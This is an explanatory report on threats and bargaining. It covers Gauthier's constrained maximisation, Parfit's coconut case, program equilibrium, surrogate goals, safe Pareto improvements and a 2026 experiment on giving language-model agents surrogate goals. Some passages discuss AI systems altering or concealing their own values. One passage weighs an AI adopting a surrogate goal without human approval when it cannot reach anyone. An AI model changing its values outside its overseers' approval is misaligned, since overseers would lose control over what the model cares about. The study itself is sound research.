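Even if all the bargainers renounced threats, this would not help people excluded from the bargain. The proviso binds only those who intend to cooperate. Suppose a strong man and a weak one each get 1 alone and 3 by working together, but the strong man can get 4 by killing the other and taking what he has. The strong man has no reason to cooperate, so on Gauthier's theory nothing protects the weak one. If the weak man could contribute less, a smaller gain from killing him would be enough to outweigh cooperation. Someone who can contribute nothing, as may be true of an infant, an animal or a severely disabled person, depends entirely on whether somebody powerful happens to care about them.

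Altruism can protect the weak man where rational agreement cannot. If the strong man gives the weak man's welfare enough weight, he will spare him without any bargain. But a third party can then use the strong man's concern to put pressure on him.

Michael Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018) tries to protect weak parties without appealing to kindness. Its theory applies only to serious conflicts between people who share no moral principles and would otherwise fight. Moehler would first raise each side's disagreement payoff to at least its basic needs, where the disputed goods allow, and then apply Nash's solution. If 10 units are in dispute and a fight would leave the sides with 4 and 0, Nash's solution alone gives them 7 and 3. If each side needs 2 units to meet its basic needs, Moehler's rule gives them 6 and 4.

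He argues for the floor on the grounds that people who cannot meet their basic needs have an incentive to turn to violence, and that even the weakest can kill the strongest. The floor therefore depends on the harm that weak people could do. It offers nothing to an infant, who can neither fight nor bargain, unless someone else will fight for him.

In *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, Messina and Wiens (2020) rebuilt Moehler's informal argument as a repeated game and found that it works only with assumptions beyond ordinary instrumental rationality. In the example above, any division that gives the stronger side more than 4 and the weaker side more than nothing is better for both than fighting. Self-interest alone gives them reason to settle on one of these divisions, but it doesn't determine which one.

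### Deterrence and Gauthier's change of mind

Gauthier had not always held that rational people would refuse to carry out threats. His 1984 article "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" dealt with nuclear deterrence. *Devil's bargains and the real world*, an essay by the philosopher David Lewis, sets out the paradox that intending to retaliate seems right if it is the best way to prevent harm, yet actually retaliating would do further harm to no purpose.

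Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation adds another 100. If the attack is certain without a sincere intention to retaliate and 5% likely with one, forming the intention reduces the expected harm from 100 units to 10. Gauthier argued in 1984 that forming the intention was therefore rational, and that acting on a rational intention was also rational, even after deterrence had failed.

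Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) proposed a test that separates promises from threats. Under this test, carrying out a commitment is rational only if it leaves a person better off than if she had never made the commitment. He illustrates the test with two stories about farmers, and this report adds the numbers below.

In one story, a farmer's crops will be ready a week before her neighbour's. He will help her harvest only if she sincerely assures him that she will help him in return. She is about to sell her farm and move to Florida, so her reputation no longer matters to her. She gains 5 from his help and would lose 2 by helping him. In the other, she and her neighbour share the upkeep of a lane. Each gains 10 from the lane and gives up 3 to maintain it. He plans to stop contributing because he expects her to maintain it alone. She threatens to let the lane fall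 into ruin if he stops.

| What happens | Harvest: her payoff | Lane: her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no commitment | 0 | 4 |
| Her commitment has the effect she wants | 3 | 7 |
| She has to act on it, and does | 3 | 0 |
| She has to act on it, and backs out | 5 | 4 |

If her assurance works, she has to keep it. That gives her 3, which is less than she would get by cheating but more than she would have had without the assurance. She has to carry out her threat only if it fails, and letting the lane fall into ruin then leaves her with nothing, when she could have had 4 by never threatening. By Gauthier's test, she should keep the assurance and abandon the threat. Since she knows this beforehand, she cannot sincerely make the threat.

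The test doesn't require people to keep every promise. Someone who forgets he has an important interview and promises to meet a friend for a chat at the same time may break his promise, because keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had promised nothing. But a buyer who offered $100 for something he could have had for $50 should still pay if he gains from the purchase even at that price. Sellers would not trust a buyer who kept his offers only when he couldn't have got a lower price.

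Gauthier observed that if this account was correct, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken, and added that he would not be altogether unhappy to find that out. The account would also give the missing reason why constrained maximisers can bind themselves to cooperate but not to threaten.

The new test creates a difficulty for targets, however, because a commitment to refuse threats also works best when nobody has to act on it. Suppose Bob has committed himself to refusing, and Alice demands $1,000 anyway. Carol's loss matters to him as much as losing $3,000. If this is the only threat he would ever have received, refusing leaves him worse off than if he had never made the commitment, so by Gauthier's test he should pay. If his commitment has already spared him three other such demands, he would have paid $4,000 without it, so he should refuse. But a threatener with many targets can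 use the same reasoning. If the payments he has collected exceed what he loses by punishing one refusal, his commitment to carry out his threats also passes the test.

### Which commitments survive the moment of action?

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that no version of Gauthier's view handles both promises and threats. In his example, two people who can read each other perfectly are alone on a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who protects herself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

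Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one had good reason to acquire it, so she should keep the coconut and die. He later added that she must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made her life go better. Parfit replied by supposing that the disposition once saved her life and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Her disposition has done her more good than harm so far, but refusing to hand over the coconut would still be absurd.

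Gauthier could say that a disposition must be in a person's interest at the moment she acts on it. The person being threatened may then hand over the coconut, but the same rule lets the farmer break her promise to her neighbour. Being trustworthy helped the farmer while she was persuading him, but it is against her interest by the time his crops are ready.

MacIntosh (2013) calls this the reversion problem in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer's original aims give her a reason to go back to straightforward maximising. The neighbour can foresee this, so he doesn't help. Neither of Gauthier's theories makes her assurance any more believable than her threat.

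MacIntosh also doubts that the line between assurances and threats is in the right place. Suppose the neighbour will make it 80% likely that he helps her if she binds herself to help him afterwards, whether or not he has helped. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, that commitment gives her an average of 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, compared with 1 if neither helps. It looks like an assurance, but one time in five she would have to help him even though he hadn't helped her, which would leave her worse off than if she had never committed herself. Gauthier's 1994 test forbids this commitment for the same reason that it forbids threats.

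The test also forbids the intention to retaliate that would cut the expected harm from 100 to 10. MacIntosh objects that the test saves people from an unlikely disaster by exposing them to a certain one. He also argues that it gives contradictory advice. A leader who could have himself brainwashed into wanting revenge ought to do so, because it would serve his aims, but he would then have an intention that the test forbids.

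MacIntosh's own solution is to let people change what they care about. If making a threat or promise would serve someone's present aims, they should come to want to carry it out for its own sake. The leader comes to value retaliation and the farmer keeping her word, so each acts on what they now want. MacIntosh expects many philosophers to call this bad faith, and argues that forbidding it leads back to the contradiction.

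This is close to what Frank said about emotions, and to Schwarz's proposal that an agent built to resist blackmail should have pride. It solves the reversion problem only if the new desire lasts until the moment of action and others can see that it will. It also removes Gauthier's reason to think rational people would not carry out their threats, since a threatener can learn to want revenge as easily as a farmer can learn to want to keep her word. An altruistic target could protect himself in the same way, by learning to care less about the hostages. If someone threatened them anyway, he would refuse without regret, and they would suffer the harm.

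## Conditional commitments and surrogate goals

A target who learns to care less about hostages protects himself at their expense. He could instead keep caring about them and change his commitments, either by making them depend on the other side's commitments or by giving threateners something harmless to threaten.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

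Suppose Alice and Bob play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Bob submits a program that cooperates if Alice's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If Alice submits the same program, both cooperate and she gets 3. If she submits anything else, his program defects and she gets at most 1. Each player therefore does best by matching the other's program. This lets two selfish players cooperate without later rounds to punish defection.

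Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that an unconditional commitment to cooperate by one player would not lead to mutual cooperation, because the other would still defect. Bob's conditional program behaves like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, except that Alice can read its code instead of having to judge its character.

The program is fragile, because it would defect against a copy of itself that had one extra space. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since nobody can get more than 1 from a program that always defects. Zhu and colleagues object that it may be impractical for players to reveal their strategies or source code. In their alternative, each player proposes a move, sees the other's proposal and decides whether to commit to the pair of moves. The commitment binds them only if both accept. Mutual cooperation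 is an equilibrium here too, because a player who proposes to defect can expect the other to decline.

### How readable code helps threateners

Alice needed a deposit to make Bob believe that she would press her button. If he can read her program, she can instead submit one that presses the button whenever his program refuses to pay, and his best reply is to pay. But he can also submit a program that always refuses, so being able to read code doesn't determine which side gives way.

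Alice can also use a program to extort Bob within the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose her program cooperates 40% of the time if Bob submits a program that cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. Bob averages 1.2 if he complies and gets at most 1 if he doesn't. Alice averages 4.2 when he complies, so her gain over mutual defection is 16 times his. If Bob's program cooperates only with hers, neither can do better by switching. Her program can enforce this unequal division in a single round, whereas the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson needed many rounds to enforce one like it.

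Readable commitments can also conflict in a commitment race. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems both bind their successors to demand 60% of a disputed resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if it discovers that their demands conflict. But each might expect the other to exploit this promise by demanding more, so it may prefer not to make it.

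Conditional commitments work best when the players already agree on what counts as cooperating. They do not settle how players should divide something they both want, and the target of a threat can still refuse even though the threatener has committed to punishing refusal.

### The platinum sphere

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes a way to make such punishment harmless. If an agent wants money but cares even more about staying alive, someone could threaten to kill it unless it pays. Suppose the agent changes its own values so that it also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. A threatener can now threaten to make the sphere. If the agent refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes a platinum sphere and nobody dies.

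A *surrogate goal* is a goal that an agent adds to its existing ones so that threats will be aimed at it instead of at what matters. Failing at the surrogate goal does no harm. An altruist could use one to protect hostages. For example, Bob could start to care as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money as he does about her destroying Carol's savings.

The agent still loses whatever it gives up to prevent the sphere. Baumann says it should ideally respond to threats just as it did before adopting the surrogate goal, so a threatener gets as much as ever. The surrogate goal prevents only the harm the threatener would have done if the agent had refused.

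In the earlier illustration of hidden altruism, the threatener demanded 40 from every target and spent 20 harming the hostage of each one who refused. Suppose he now threatens to burn 20 instead, and every target reacts as they would to the threat against the hostage.

| | Threat to harm hostages | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Targets who pay | 60% | 60% |
| Average payment per threat | 24 | 24 |
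| Threatener's average earnings | 16 | 16 |
| Average harm to hostages | 40 | 0 |

When the threatener knew how altruistic each target was, every target paid and no hostage was harmed, so a surrogate goal would have made no difference. A surrogate goal helps when the threatener and the target misjudge each other.

### What a surrogate goal needs

A surrogate goal must not interfere with the agent's ordinary aims. Baumann chose the sphere because nobody is likely to make one by accident, so the agent will rarely need to use resources to prevent it. Alternatively, the agent could care about spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat. It would then need to tell threats from trade, which is as hard here as it is for a policy of refusing threats.

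The surrogate must also be separate from what the agent really values. "Prevent murder" would be a bad surrogate for someone who wants to stay alive, because one death threat would target both goals. Even with the sphere, a threatener might strengthen the threat by adding that they will kill the agent too. Baumann suggests making the agent's dislike grow with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wants more leverage can threaten a bigger sphere instead.

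The threatener also has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate. If he suspects a trick, he will threaten the original goal, and the agent will be no better off. An agent that has already changed its values has a reason to hide the change, since anyone who learns about it may use it to make threats. Announcing the change beforehand is therefore easier. Baumann suggests that developers could give AI systems a surrogate goal from the start, and that a threatener might check an AI system's values by running an accurate simulation of it.

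Finally, adopting a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive, a requirement Baumann calls *threatener-neutrality*. If surrogate threats are less profitable, threateners may punish the agent for adopting the goal by harming what it originally cared about. If they are more profitable, threateners will make more of them. In the hidden-altruism illustration, a threatener who had to spend 30 preparing each threat made none, because he could expect to earn only 16 from it. If threatening to burn money required no preparation, his expected profit would be the whole 16, and he would start making threats.

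Neutrality is hard to maintain because costs change. Better mining could make platinum cheap without changing the cost of killing someone. Baumann therefore looks for a surrogate whose cost to the threatener rises and falls with the cost of the real threat.

Using a surrogate goal becomes even harder when several people care about the same hostage. Suppose ten relatives would each pay up to 10 to protect Carol. A threat against her could bring in almost 100, but a threat against one relative's private surrogate could bring in only 10, so the threatener would still choose Carol. The relatives could all adopt the same surrogate. But if people with different loved ones also adopted it, they might pay to stop threats that would otherwise have targeted strangers.

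Baumann reports Yudkowsky's objection that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Once the agent really cares about spheres, it has a reason to protect them with a second surrogate, or to stop caring about them so that nobody can use them against it. Baumann replies that the agent could bind itself not to change its values again, or could value keeping them for its own sake, though it is unclear how to build this in.

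People can't easily adopt values in this way. Baumann tentatively suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work somewhat like surrogate goals, with the flag standing in for the country. If so, probably no one planned it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turned this idea into a more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it leaves nobody worse off, and a *safe Pareto improvement* if this is certain in advance, without anyone having to estimate how the parties would otherwise have bargained.

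In their main example, geologists find oil in a desert between two countries. Each country can raise an army or not, and can demand the desert or refrain. The payoffs are as follows, with the row country's first.

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
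| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. A country always does better with an army than without one, so both representatives will raise armies and choose either to demand the desert or to refrain. If both demand it, the countries go to war and each loses 3.

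The countries can avoid war by telling their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it gave each country −3, although without armies it actually gives each country 1. The representatives then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3, and otherwise the payoffs are unchanged.

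Suppose each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium. War then breaks out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know how often their representatives would make demands, because the new instructions can't hurt either country however often they would.

The instructions must be conditional, because if one country disarmed and the other didn't, the armed country would get 5 and the disarmed one −5. Each country therefore tells its representative to follow the new instructions only if the other representative has the same ones, much as Bob's program cooperates only with a copy of itself.

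Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves. Under these assumptions, finding out whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement can require an impractical amount of computation.

Sometimes only one side needs to give new instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. One is inclined to steal it, so the other guards it closely, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can commit it not to steal, which makes the guarding unnecessary. She also tells it to value the robots' projects as it would have if the guarding had continued, so that the choice of project does not change. A surrogate goal is also one-sided, because the target changes what his agent cares about and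 the threatener can keep his own aims.

### An experiment with language models

For several years, work on surrogate goals was entirely theoretical. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues reported what they believe is the first experiment. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat.

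The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money spreading rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The models had to say whether the target should give in, and the researchers collected 20 answers to each threat to estimate how often the models would say yes.

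Unexpectedly, even strong models in preliminary tests often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few pointless threats in their training data. People who threaten to do something apparently harmless usually have a reason to think the target would mind. Some models had the opposite problem and seemed inclined never to give in to any threat.

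A surrogate goal is trivial to implement in an agent that responds to every threat in the same way, so the researchers told the models to ignore pointless threats and give in to highly effective ones. The results therefore don't show how models respond to threats without such detailed instructions.

The researchers compared three main methods:

- *Prompting* explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
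- *Fine-tuning* trained the model further on examples. In the simplest version, the researchers paired each threat to burn money with answers that the model had already given to the matching ordinary threat.
- The *three-step method* asked a model whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If it did, a second prompt asked for a translation into an ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response to the translation.

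Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model that responded saw only the ordinary threat. If it had known that the real threat was to burn money, it might have refused, reasoning that nobody would be hurt.

The researchers scored each method by taking the difference between how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat and how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one, squaring it, and averaging the result over the scenarios. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. They also subtracted the squared difference expected from chance, which can push a score slightly below zero. For example, if a model gives in to both threats exactly half the time, two sets of 20 answers will have an average squared difference of 0.025, as if the true rates were 16 points apart.

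Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and prompting did much worse. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the results come from models much older than the publication date suggests. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

The methods also differed in their side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 situations in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. A well-designed surrogate goal should not change how a model acts in these situations. The table gives the approximate change in how often the models acted to save the money.

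| Method | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | a little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | more than 10 |

Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some general ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and had fewer side effects.

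The experiment tested only the target's side. No threatener had to choose between harming the target and burning money, so the experiment gives no evidence that a threatener would choose to burn money. The models also had only two options, to give in or to refuse. A real business might respond to a threat of negative advertising by preparing its own advertisements, and it's unclear what the equivalent response to a money-burning threat would be.

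### Why a threatener might accept the substitute

If the target responds to both threats in the same way and they take the same effort, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. He could keep threatening hostages out of habit. The target can give him a reason to switch by being slightly less willing to give in to real threats. But this also changes how the target responds to a threatener who has never heard of the surrogate goal or doesn't understand it, possibly for the worse.

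The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the substitute slightly cheaper for the threatener. Suppose the targets respond to a threat to burn 19 as they would to a threat to harm a hostage at a cost of 20. In the hidden-altruism illustration, the threatener then earns 16.4 per threat by threatening to burn money, compared with 16 by threatening hostages.

A threatener who doubts that the targets care about the money needs a bigger discount. Suppose he expects one in ten of those who would pay to protect a hostage to refuse when he threatens only to burn money. He then expects 54% to pay, so threatening to burn money earns him at least 16 only if he has to burn no more than about 12 after each refusal. At that limit, he earns about 19 if his doubts are wrong. A discount big enough to persuade a sceptical threatener therefore makes threats more profitable for everyone who believes the target.

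A surrogate goal works only on threateners who see harm as a means of getting something else. A small incentive to threaten the surrogate instead won't persuade someone whose aim is to hurt the hostage.

### Does safety encourage bolder demands?

People may take more risks when they know the damage will be limited, as some do when they have insurance. In the desert example, a representative who always demands the desert risks a war in which his country loses 3. Under the new instructions, his country gets 2 if the other side backs down and 1 if it doesn't. The country now has a reason to choose a bolder representative, or to hint to its current one that he needn't worry about clashes. If the other country expects this, it may refuse to take part.

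The same problem arises with threats. Once a refusal can only lead Alice to burn her own money, Bob would like his agent to refuse. But if Alice expects this, she will go back to threatening Carol. So Bob has to leave the decision to the agent, acting on its new values.

A threatener may also demand more if the substitute costs him less. In the hidden-altruism illustration, his best demand is 40 when carrying out a threat costs him 20, but 50 if the substitute costs him nothing. The share of targets who pay then falls from 60% to 50%, but his earnings per threat rise from 16 to 25 on average.

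The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two tests of whether safety has made an agent bolder. An agent satisfies *participation independence* if it demands what it would have demanded had the other side not joined the safe Pareto improvement. It satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if it demands what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that the other side would not join.

An agent can pass the test of participation independence and still fail the other. Suppose it expects most people to join, so it demands 60% of whatever is in dispute, even from those who don't join. It passes the participation independence test because its demand is the same whether or not a particular opponent joins. But if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the opponent wouldn't join, expecting safety has led it to demand more, and the resulting conflict will be real.

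The Center is less sure that foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, an agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets its demands cares about the threats those demands might provoke. If its owner sets the demands first, knowing that threats will soon be harmless to him, he has little reason to keep them modest.

An agent can also miss the right time to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This precaution is sensible for other reasons, but it could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it cannot reach anyone.

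### Which improvement to choose

Two sides can both want to avoid a disaster and still disagree about what should replace it. In the desert example, one country might propose replacing war with a clash without armies, which is worth 1 to each country. The other might propose that it get the desert whenever there would have been a war, so that it gets 2 and its neighbour gets 0. Both countries would do better under either proposal than in a war, which is worth −3 to each, but if each insists on its own proposal, they still end up at war. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this selection problem.

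DiGiovanni (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studies a partial solution called *renegotiation*. Each side submits a program that bargains as it would without renegotiation. If bargaining fails and both programs allow renegotiation, each proposes less destructive outcomes, and they adopt one that both proposed. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of replacing a real war with a simulated one whose result both sides agree to honour, and mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

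Each side can offer several fallback outcomes, which makes it more likely that their proposals overlap. To avoid rewarding stubbornness, each side offers only outcomes that are no better for the other than giving in completely. Suppose two sides each demand all of a prize worth 10. Fighting would leave each with −5, while a side that gave in would get 0. Renegotiation can then guarantee each side at least 0, and neither side gains from bargaining harder just to reach the fallback. DiGiovanni also proves that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this.

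According to the Center's summary, each side has reason to take part under certain assumptions. It must not expect that opponents who refuse to renegotiate will bargain harder against those who do. It must also be able to verify what the other program would have done in different circumstances, which requires even more openness than a conditional program in the prisoner's dilemma. The proofs assume that both sides commit independently, though the Center says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on this. The Center also finds that one of the published procedures is flawed because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites others to exploit it.

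A further objection is that although a safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than the bargaining it replaces, some other strategy might be better still for one of the parties. The Center credits Oesterheld with raising this problem. In the hidden-altruism illustration, the targets still pay an average of 24 per threat after adopting surrogate goals. They would pay nothing if they could deter every threat by committing to refuse.

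An agent can combine a refusal policy with a surrogate goal. The main drawback of a refusal policy is the harm to hostages when someone makes a threat despite it, and a surrogate goal prevents that harm if the threatener is willing to threaten the surrogate instead. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before any policy that makes threats less profitable, so that anyone who wants to punish the policy already has something harmless to attack.
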